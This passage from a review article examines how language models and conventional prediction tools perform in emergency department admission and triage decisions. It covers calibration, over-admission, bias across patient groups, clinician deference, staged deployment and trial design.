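| Conventional ensemble alone | 0.878 | 82.9% |

Giving GPT-4 the cases of retrieved patients improved its predictions, and giving it the conventional models' probabilities improved them more. But with both, GPT-4 only matched the ensemble that had supplied some of its information, so there is little sign that GPT-4 improved the ranking. Mount Sinai describes the two results as statistically similar. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. If the test patients had the same 18.5% admission rate, predicting discharge for everyone would have been 81.5% accurate, better than GPT-4 alone.

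A language model can still add something to conventional methods. In *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department*, a logistic regression trained on the words of the case reports had an AUROC of 0.849. A weighted average of that regression, an XGBoost model and the language model's admission score, which had 40% of the weight, reached 0.888. The two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap, and the regression alone was not the strongest possible comparison, so the size of the language model's contribution is unclear.

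Examples from earlier patients seem to help a model only when those patients resemble the current one. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, asked a model, apparently GPT-4o, to predict Emergency Severity Index levels at a US hospital. Its weighted kappa was 0.56 with no examples, 0.55 with 40 examples not chosen for similarity, and 0.65 with 40 similar patients. The examples came from 2014 to 2016 and the test patients from 2017 to 2019, so records several years old still helped. The study measured urgency, and no one has shown that retrieving similar patients reduces over-admission.

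### Return visits at Stanford

The largest comparison of these methods tested how well they predict return visits rather than doctors' admission decisions. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Emergency Department Revisit Predictors*, Chen, Luo and colleagues used 138,010 Stanford visits that ended in discharge. They tested the methods on 17,488 of these visits, 16.45% of which led to another emergency visit within 30 days.

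Some models directly classified a patient's risk as high or low. Other methods used a language model to turn each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar records. A conventional classifier can then learn from the embeddings which patients return. The researchers also trained LightGBM, a conventional method similar to XGBoost, on structured data such as diagnoses, orders and laboratory results, without a language model.

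The study reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value and range from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Calling every patient high-risk (calculated from the return rate) | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o with 10 similar earlier visits | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.7, direct answer | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 with 10 similar earlier visits | 0.42 |
| LightGBM trained on embeddings | 0.44 to 0.45 |
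| LightGBM trained on structured data | 0.46 |

The structured-data model's advantage may come partly from its threshold. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave it the best F1 score on a separate set of visits, while the language models answered only "high" or "low", which left no threshold to adjust. Retrieval also accounts for some of the performance listed under the language model in the table. Simply counting how many of the 500 most similar visits had led to a return scored 0.41, almost as well as Claude 3.7 with its ten examples.

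The prompt stated that 17.45% of patients return, so the study partly tests whether giving a model the base rate stops it from flagging too many patients. DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 both had a sensitivity above 85% and a positive predictive value below 20%, so they must have flagged about 70% of patients or more as high-risk despite being given the rate. A model might reasonably classify a 20% risk as "high", and the study did not run the same prompt without the rate. Still, stating the base rate was clearly not enough to bring the number of patients they flagged close to the number who returned.

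After examining the models' reasoning, the researchers suggest that it gave too much weight to medical history and similar past visits, gave too little to protective factors, and was risk-averse. The same tendencies would lead to over-admission, but doctors had already judged all of these patients fit to go home, and a model might do better in a group that includes obvious admissions.

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger lead for conventional methods over older language models. On records from two US medical centres, GPT-4 had AUROCs of 0.629 and 0.602, compared with 0.847 and 0.894 for locally trained models. At one centre, its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.251, while predicting 50% for every patient would give 0.25.

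A hospital with few labelled cases has less reason to prefer a conventional model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, XGBoost needed about 200 labelled visits to rank patients at triage as well as MedJev did with none. But recalibrating MedJev well also takes about 200 labelled visits. A hospital that has collected them could train XGBoost on the same visits and use whichever model ranks new patients better.

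### Giving the model the hospital's rules

A general-purpose model lacks information about a particular hospital's wards and policies. Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, tested whether supplying this information helps. They used 31 cases: 21 real patients and 10 invented ones at borderline risk. An emergency physician applied the hospital's chest pain policy to choose one of five levels of care for each case: discharge, observation, an ordinary ward, a ward with heart monitoring, or intensive care and the catheter laboratory. A second physician agreed in 30 of the 31.

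Without the policy, GPT-5.5 chose too high a level of care in 22 cases, too low a level in 3 and the right level in 6. It put 77% of patients in a monitored bed or intensive care, compared with 26% under the policy. Some of the 22 errors placed a patient in a monitored ward instead of an ordinary one, so not all of them are over-admissions.

The researchers also tested three versions that received a national chest pain guideline and the hospital's policy, and OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that answers from medical literature. All four agreed with the physician more closely than GPT-5.5 alone did. But OpenEvidence and the version that received all the cases in one batch made the opposite error, with 6 answers too high and 14 too low, mainly because they sent patients to observation and this hospital had no observation pathway.

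If the model recommends observation at a hospital that has no observation pathway, staff may treat the answer as "not admitted" and send the patient home, or as "keep in hospital" and use a ward bed. Lutz and colleagues recommend restricting the model to the dispositions that the hospital offers. That would remove the impossible answers, but the study did not test where those patients would go instead, and a model that can no longer choose observation might return to over-admission. Because the study covered 31 cases from one hospital, the change in direction is better established than its size.

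Telephone triage services already have much more complete rules. For each complaint, a nurse works through a list of yes-or-no questions, starting with those where a "yes" requires an ambulance and ending with those where it allows care at home. The first "yes" determines what the caller should do. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.2 follows this procedure. The model reads the nurse's note, selects one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions. A fixed rule then assigns the disposition from the first "yes", so the model never chooses it.

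| Method, on 566 written cases | Accuracy | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 with the selected guideline in the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold alone would not usually achieve. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline, and answering the questions one by one added another five points. Web search barely helped, and step-back prompting with general medical principles lowered accuracy in the San Francisco emergency cases. The benefit seems to come from the specific rules that define the correct answer.

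The main weakness of the test is that the guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, and built each one to test a specific question in one guideline. When Janiszewski and colleagues tried ALLMTS on two sets of cases from other researchers, its accuracy was 41% on one and 58% on the other. Clinical experts judged those cases too short to settle without asking the caller another question. ALLMTS treats anything the note does not mention as absent, so a missing detail usually makes a patient look less ill. In an emergency department, where first notes are often incomplete, that rule could replace over-admission with missed illness.

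The chest pain results are worse than those of ALLMTS partly because the telephone rules cover each step from complaint to disposition and list every permitted answer, while a chest pain policy leaves more to judgement. Benning and colleagues' results from Germany fall between the two. Across the 16 models, agreement with the nurses' urgency levels ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that led the model through triage in structured steps reached the top of that range. However, most complaints seen in emergency departments have no set of rules as complete as the telephone rules for deciding who needs a bed.

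### Errors that cancel out in the average

Correcting a model's average prediction can still leave the probabilities wrong for nearly every patient. For example, in a hospital with equal numbers of younger and older patients, a model might give younger patients a 20% chance of admission when doctors admit 10%, and older patients a 40% chance when doctors admit 50%. The average prediction would be 30%, which matches the true rate, so checking only the average would not reveal the errors. The model would still over-admit younger patients and send home older patients who needed a bed. Raising or lowering every probability by the same amount would improve the predictions for one group and worsen them for the other.

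In almost all of their errors in the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots recommended care that was too urgent. Raising the threshold for emergency care for everyone could reduce those errors, but it could also make misses more common for one type of complaint. Of the 23 missed emergencies, 17 involved patients whose mental state was deteriorating, such as a person with panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. The chatbots often justified waiting by pointing out that the patient was not suicidal or violent.

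A model's answer can also change when only the patient's sex or race changes. Lee, Shang and colleagues gave seven older models the same triage records with 12 combinations of sex and race. With a plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black women an average urgency level of 2.52 and white men 3.10, where a lower number is more urgent. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences. Asking Claude 3 Sonnet to reason step by step removed its significant differences, but GPT-4o still showed significant differences by race when given the same instruction. Srirag and colleagues cite other research in which models overtriaged patients from marginalised groups whose clinical details matched those of other patients.

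To find such errors, a hospital can compare predicted and actual admission rates by age, sex, race and complaint. It should also compare sensitivity and specificity, because predictions can be accurate on average in two groups while the model ranks patients well in only one. Equal results across groups are not enough, because a model that guesses can be equally inaccurate for all of them. Brown and colleagues found GPT-4 the fairest of their models by the measures they chose, but it was poor at distinguishing patients who had the predicted outcome from those who did not.

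Calibration is harder to check for combinations of characteristics. Four age bands, two sexes, six racial groups and ten complaints produce 480 groups, so 10,000 visits would average about 21 per group. The model would appear badly calibrated in some groups by chance, while real errors in others would go unnoticed. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, identify the number of possible groups as the main difficulty in auditing calibration.

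Fitting a separate a and b for every group would again require more patients than are available. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, propose a method that adjusts a finished model's probabilities across overlapping groups and measures each error relative to the group's actual admission rate. An error of five percentage points therefore counts for more in a group with a 10% admission rate than in one with a 50% rate. In tests on emergency admissions, the method made calibration more even with almost no loss of classification performance. They tested conventional risk models, but the method needs only probabilities and outcomes, so it could also work on a language model's output.

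Calibration by group still depends on whose decisions the hospital treats as correct. If its doctors have been sending home too many patients from one group, a model calibrated to their decisions will predict too few admissions for that group, and the check will show no error. The hospital can discover that the doctors' threshold was wrong only from reviewed cases and records of what happened to patients after discharge.

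## Using the predictions in an emergency department

A hospital with a well-calibrated model still has to decide who sees its predictions and when. It can show a predicted 40% chance of admission to a bed manager planning for the evening, to a doctor choosing a disposition, or to a doctor who has already decided to send the patient home. Over-admission causes a different problem in each case.

| Use | Who sees the prediction | When | What follows | What over-admission does |
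|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting beds | Bed manager | Hours before the decision | Wards prepare a number of beds | Reserved beds stand empty |
| Advising on disposition | Treating doctor | After tests and treatment | The doctor admits or discharges | More patients stay in hospital |
| Rechecking discharges | Treating doctor | After the doctor has chosen discharge | The doctor reconsiders flagged patients | Doctors get too many alerts |

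Forecasting bed demand tolerates the most error, because a bed manager sees the true number every night and can scale down a forecast that is always too high by the same proportion. A department with 200 visits a day and San Francisco's admission rate needs about 48 beds. If Claude Opus 5 over-admitted as much as it did at Stanford, it would forecast 55. GPT-4-turbo with its best prompt would forecast 130.

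Nurses over-predict admissions at this stage too. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes a two-month comparison between more than 500 triage nurses and a trained model. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the nurses were 81.6% accurate across 46,912 visits, with a sensitivity of 64.8% and a specificity of 85.7%. The model was 85.4% accurate, with a sensitivity of 70.8%. These figures imply that the hospitals admitted about 20% of patients, and that the nurses and the model each predicted about 1.2 admissions for every actual admission.

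Disposition advice is not corrected nightly in this way, because a doctor who admits an extra patient rarely learns whether that patient would have been fine at home.

Rechecking discharges can overwhelm doctors with alerts. GPT-4-turbo's best prompt would have flagged 417 of every 762 discharges in San Francisco, or about 83 a day in a department with 200 daily visits. At three minutes each, these flags would take more than four hours of a doctor's time. Rechecking discharges can only add admissions, so a hospital worried about over-admission could also ask doctors to reconsider planned admissions that the model rates as low-risk.

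### A triage tool in three US departments

TriageGO, a tool in live use, applies admission predictions even earlier, when a nurse rates the patient's urgency. It is a set of conventional prediction models trained on each department's own records, not a language model. Taylor and colleagues first reported how it affected three emergency departments in one US health system, and Levin (2026) analysed the same departments' finances in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*.

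TriageGO uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate the chances of admission, of emergency surgery, and of intensive care or death in hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the chance of surgery, intensive care or death is high enough. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, with a short explanation, and can choose a different one.

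If a model overestimated the chance of admission for a patient with a minor problem, the patient would be placed at level 3, where waits are long, instead of on the fast track that many departments run for levels 4 and 5. The patient would wait longer but would not be admitted as a result.

The nurses' ratings became less urgent after the departments adopted the tool. The researchers compared the 180 days before each adoption with the 180 days after, between 2021 and 2023.

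| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Patients rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space. The study had no comparison departments, so a change in the kind of patients arriving could explain some of the shift in ratings. But even if every additional visit had been for a minor problem, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen only to about 30%. The shift does not show whether each new rating was right, and a patient wrongly moved from level 3 to level 4 could come to harm.

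Levin attributes 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool after adjusting for other changes. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. The hospitals' estimated gain after costs is $12.6 million if most of their costs stay fixed as patient numbers rise, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same as before. Some of the authors work for Danaher and Radiometer, companies with a commercial interest in the tool.

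### Advice on where to treat pneumonia

ePNa comes closer to disposition advice. It is a program that applies US pneumonia guidelines to the patient's electronic record and recommends home, a ward or intensive care, along with tests and antibiotics. Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, introduced it in stages at 16 community hospitals and followed 6,848 patients. The share of patients whom doctors sent home rose from 29.2% to 46.9%.

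So computer advice does not have to raise admissions. It is less clear how much of this increase in discharges ePNa caused, because the later patients were healthier. Their median age was 63 instead of 68, and their average predicted risk of death was 4% instead of 7%. The change in disposition remained statistically significant after adjustment for severity, but discharges also rose, from 15.1% to 24.2%, among patients who met ePNa's criteria for a ward bed. Following ePNa's advice cannot explain that rise, so some of the overall increase probably reflects a general move towards treating pneumonia at home.

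Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% to 4.8% across all patients, and the odds of death were 38% lower after adjustment. Among patients sent home, 6.1% went into hospital within a week, compared with 5.2% before. The difference was not significant, but the uncertainty range runs from 16% lower odds to 71% higher odds. A small rise would be unsurprising, since a department that discharges more patients usually sends home some sicker ones.

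Doctors used ePNa for 67% of eligible patients overall but only 36% at the smaller rural hospitals. Relias Media's *Decision Support Tool Boosts Outcomes for ED Patients with Pneumonia* offers an explanation. In small hospitals, the family doctor who sees the patient in the emergency department often continues to treat them on the ward, but the program ended with orders written for an emergency physician.

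Of the patients whom doctors sent home against ePNa's advice, 7.2% died within 30 days, compared with 0.46% of those ePNa would have discharged. Dean and colleagues reviewed 52 of these discharges against advice and found that in 20 cases the patient had reportedly declined admission. Many others had low oxygen levels and went home with an oxygen supply. Doctors had used ePNa in only 10 of the 52 cases, so most of these discharges were not decisions to reject its advice.

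Doctors also admitted fewer patients when they saw an AI tool's readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compared days when doctors saw the readings with days when they didn't. They admitted 52.2% of patients on the days with AI and 59.5% on the days without. However, average levels of a blood marker of heart strain differed widely between the two groups, so the patients may not have been equally ill.

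### When doctors ignore a prediction and when they follow it

An accurate prediction may not change care. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of 1,303 emergency patients in Maastricht, the Netherlands. For 644 of them, doctors saw RISKINDEX, a score that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to predict death within 31 days. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own impressions. The score was higher than doctors expected in about a quarter of cases, but it changed the treatment plan for only one patient. Admissions were similar with and without the score.

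The doctors saw the score after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. It gave a risk of death but no advice on what to do about it, and since 62.5% of patients were admitted anyway, a high score often could not change the admission decision. ePNa, by contrast, attached its advice to orders that the doctor needed to write. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review, similarly contrasts tools built into clinical work with tools that only issue alerts.

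A prediction can also change how much risk a doctor accepts. *Testing and Treatment Thresholds for Pediatric Pneumonia in the Emergency Department* surveyed 208 physicians about children with possible pneumonia. Before they knew a model's estimate, half of them would treat at a 66.1% probability of pneumonia. Once they knew it, that treatment threshold fell to 58.0%, and the threshold for ordering tests fell from 17.6% to 13.5%. If admission works the same way, doctors could start admitting at a lower probability than the hospital had planned for, even with a perfectly calibrated model. These are survey answers, and nobody has measured the same shift in real admissions.

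Evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong advice from language models comes mainly from the Kenyan clinics described earlier, where clinicians fully or partly adopted 59% of harmful recommendations. The contrast with Maastricht suggests that doctors are more easily swayed by specific written advice during a consultation than by a number they see after making a plan. But the two settings differ in almost every other way, and neither study randomized whether doctors received right or wrong advice about disposition.

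No known live trial of a language model reports emergency admissions. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review that also covers other kinds of AI, found that 8 of 20 studies involved live or prospective testing, on problems such as heart attack detection and antibiotic use. A Korean randomised trial by Ahn, in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, gives emergency clinicians a language model's suggestions but examines their diagnoses.

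### Trials of admission predictions at two US hospitals

Mayo Clinic's *A Study of Emergency Department AI Prediction Impact* addresses over-admission directly. A dedicated triage team in its Rochester emergency department saw an AI tool's admission predictions on 141 days and worked without them on another 141. The planned outcomes include preventable admissions, time in the department and the delay after an admission order. The registry lists the study as completed but gives no results.

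Boston Children's Hospital's *Effect of Predictive Model on ED Physician Assessments of Patient Disposition* will test whether seeing a prediction changes doctors' assessments. The hospital already coordinates beds using its Predictor of Patient Placement, a trained predictive model with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. In earlier work, 66% of the admissions that doctors predicted took place, compared with 73% of those the model predicted and 86% of those predicted by a formula combining the two.

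That improvement is the main reason to show doctors the prediction, but it may not occur in practice. At Mount Sinai, combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve performance. A formula also weighs the two opinions the same way every time, while a doctor might reject some of the model's correct predictions and accept some of its wrong ones.

The plan is to ask ten attending physicians about patients they are not treating, within an hour of each patient's arrival. Each physician assesses the patient, sees the model's prediction and the factors behind it, and then reassesses. The trial uses two versions of the model, a standard one and one tuned to be equally well calibrated across groups of patients. William La Cava, who developed the calibration method described earlier, is one of the trial's contacts.

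The trial will measure how often physicians move towards the model and whether their predictions become more accurate and fairer. Both measures are needed because if a physician changed ten answers to match the model, six correctly and four incorrectly, all ten would count as successes by agreement alone. The design is safe because the answers do not affect anyone's care, but a doctor who raises an estimate from 30% to 50% on a survey might still send the child home. Ten physicians is also a small sample, given how much doctors differ in their readiness to admit.

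Boston Children's Hospital had not begun recruiting for the trial and expected to run it from January to September 2027, according to the registry entry updated on 13 April 2026. An earlier registry record listed the trial as running from May to September 2026.

### How a model's admissions could spread

Some of the concern about deference comes from people who build these tools, including Shahar Shelly, who developed Shaked, the system already in use in Haifa. The Hebrew article *Humans Err More* (Shahaf, 2026) reports his warning that doctors may gradually lose the ability to think without help. He proposes requiring doctors to complete one step of each decision alone. The Hebrew article *First Interpret It Yourselves, Then Turn to AI* (Hadar, 2026) describes advice to doctors to form their own interpretation before consulting AI, and a fear that they will come to approve its answers without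 scrutiny. These are informed opinions, unsupported by measurements of admissions.

Doctors may also follow the model to protect themselves. If a doctor discharges a patient against the model's advice and the patient dies, a lawyer or a hospital inquiry can find the dated warning in the record. An unneeded night on a ward seldom leads to a lawsuit or an inquiry. This difference would push doctors towards admission even when they thought the model was wrong, but there is no known study of how often this happens in emergency departments.

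Once doctors act on the advice, their decisions enter the records that the hospital uses to retrain the model. Suppose doctors working alone would admit 20 of 100 similar patients. The model gives each of them a 40% chance of admission, and the doctors compromise by admitting 30. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 30% chance.

If the doctors still believe that 20 patients need a bed and compromise again, they admit 25, then 22 or 23 after the next retraining, and the error fades. If they have come to regard 30 admissions as normal, they agree with the model, and the ten extra admissions become permanent. A calibration check would not detect the extra admissions, because the model predicts 30% and the doctors admit 30%.

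Hospitals do not usually retrain a general-purpose chatbot, but they can use the same records to recalibrate its predictions and to add similar patients to its prompt. No known study has measured this feedback loop in emergency admissions. A hospital could monitor it by hiding the prediction for a random tenth of visits. In a department with 200 visits a day, that would give about 7,300 visits a year that the model did not directly influence.

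### Introducing a model in stages

A hospital can begin by running the model silently, which means that it makes a prediction for each patient when a doctor would normally see one, but the prediction is hidden. The model should be tested on live records because they are less complete than the ones researchers clean up afterwards. *Real-World Implementation* (the review of live testing) describes drops in performance from retrospective benchmarks as expected. Four weeks at 200 visits a day would include about 1,300 admissions, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within two percentage points. If the model over-admits heavily at this stage, the hospital can stop before the advice has affected anyone.

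Before doctors see any advice, the hospital agrees on a threshold with its clinicians and bed managers and limits the model to dispositions the hospital offers. It then repeats the silent test, since either change can alter the model's errors.

When the advice goes live, doctors enter their own decision before seeing it. The software records both, along with the final disposition, and asks for a reason when the doctor overrides the model. Suitable reasons would include "improved after treatment", "patient declined admission" and "relative can stay overnight". The ePNa overrides show that, without a recorded reason, sending home a patient who refused a bed would look like a doctor's mistake. The hospital's software did not reliably record when doctors had used ePNa, so Dean and colleagues had to read individual notes to find out.

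Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a language model assistant that 1,028 people used over five months at a European university hospital, mostly to find and summarise information. Users sent less feedback in routine use than during the one-month pilot, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as voluntary feedback.

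The hospital should track at least four figures together: admissions, stays of less than a day, returns that end in admission, and deaths. A rise in both admissions and stays of less than a day would suggest over-admission, while fewer admissions with more returns would suggest that the model is sending home people who need care. The hospital should also break down each figure by patient group.

Simple comparisons with last year can mislead if the patients have changed. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* describes a better method, used to evaluate CHARTwatch, a tool that warns when patients on the ward are getting worse. The evaluators identified patients from before the tool's introduction whom it would have rated high-risk, then compared them with patients it rated high-risk afterwards. An emergency department could do the same with patients for whom the model recommends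 admission.

### A trial that could detect both kinds of harm

Monitoring can reveal a change but cannot easily show that the model caused it. Researchers would need to randomise to establish that, and what they randomise affects the answer.

Assigning individual patients to the two groups would be a poor choice because the same doctors would treat both. *PLUS-IS-LESS project*, the protocol for a Swiss trial of antibiotic decisions, warns that doctors apply what they learn from a tool to patients in the control group. Alternating days with and without the model would have the same weakness, and a patient admitted on Monday because of the model might still occupy a bed on Tuesday, when doctors are supposed to work without it.

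Whole departments are the better unit to randomise. Researchers could randomise the order in which, say, 12 departments switch from running the model silently to showing doctors its advice. This would separate the model's effect from trends over time better than ePNa's planned order did. The model would run silently in the departments still waiting, so that researchers could compare patients across all departments whom the model would admit but the doctor was inclined to send home. Some departments could receive advice before the doctor decides, while others could use the model only to recheck planned discharges.

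The trial needs two main outcomes. One is the share of patients admitted. Clinicians who do not know which department used the model should review a sample of cases to judge whether each patient needed a bed. The other is serious harm within 30 days of arrival, such as death or a return that leads to intensive care or emergency surgery. Researchers should count this harm among all arrivals, including those admitted. If the model causes more moderately ill people to be admitted, the patients still discharged will be healthier on average, and their results will improve even if admission helped nobody.

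A trial needs far more patients to detect a rise in serious harm than a rise in admissions. With patients randomised individually, it would need about 7,400 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in admissions from 24% to 26%. If 1% of arrivals suffer serious harm, it would need about 28,000 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise to 1.25%. Randomising departments increases both numbers, because patients in the same department resemble each other. A trial large enough only to detect a change in admissions could show that a model saves beds but fail to detect an increase in serious harm.
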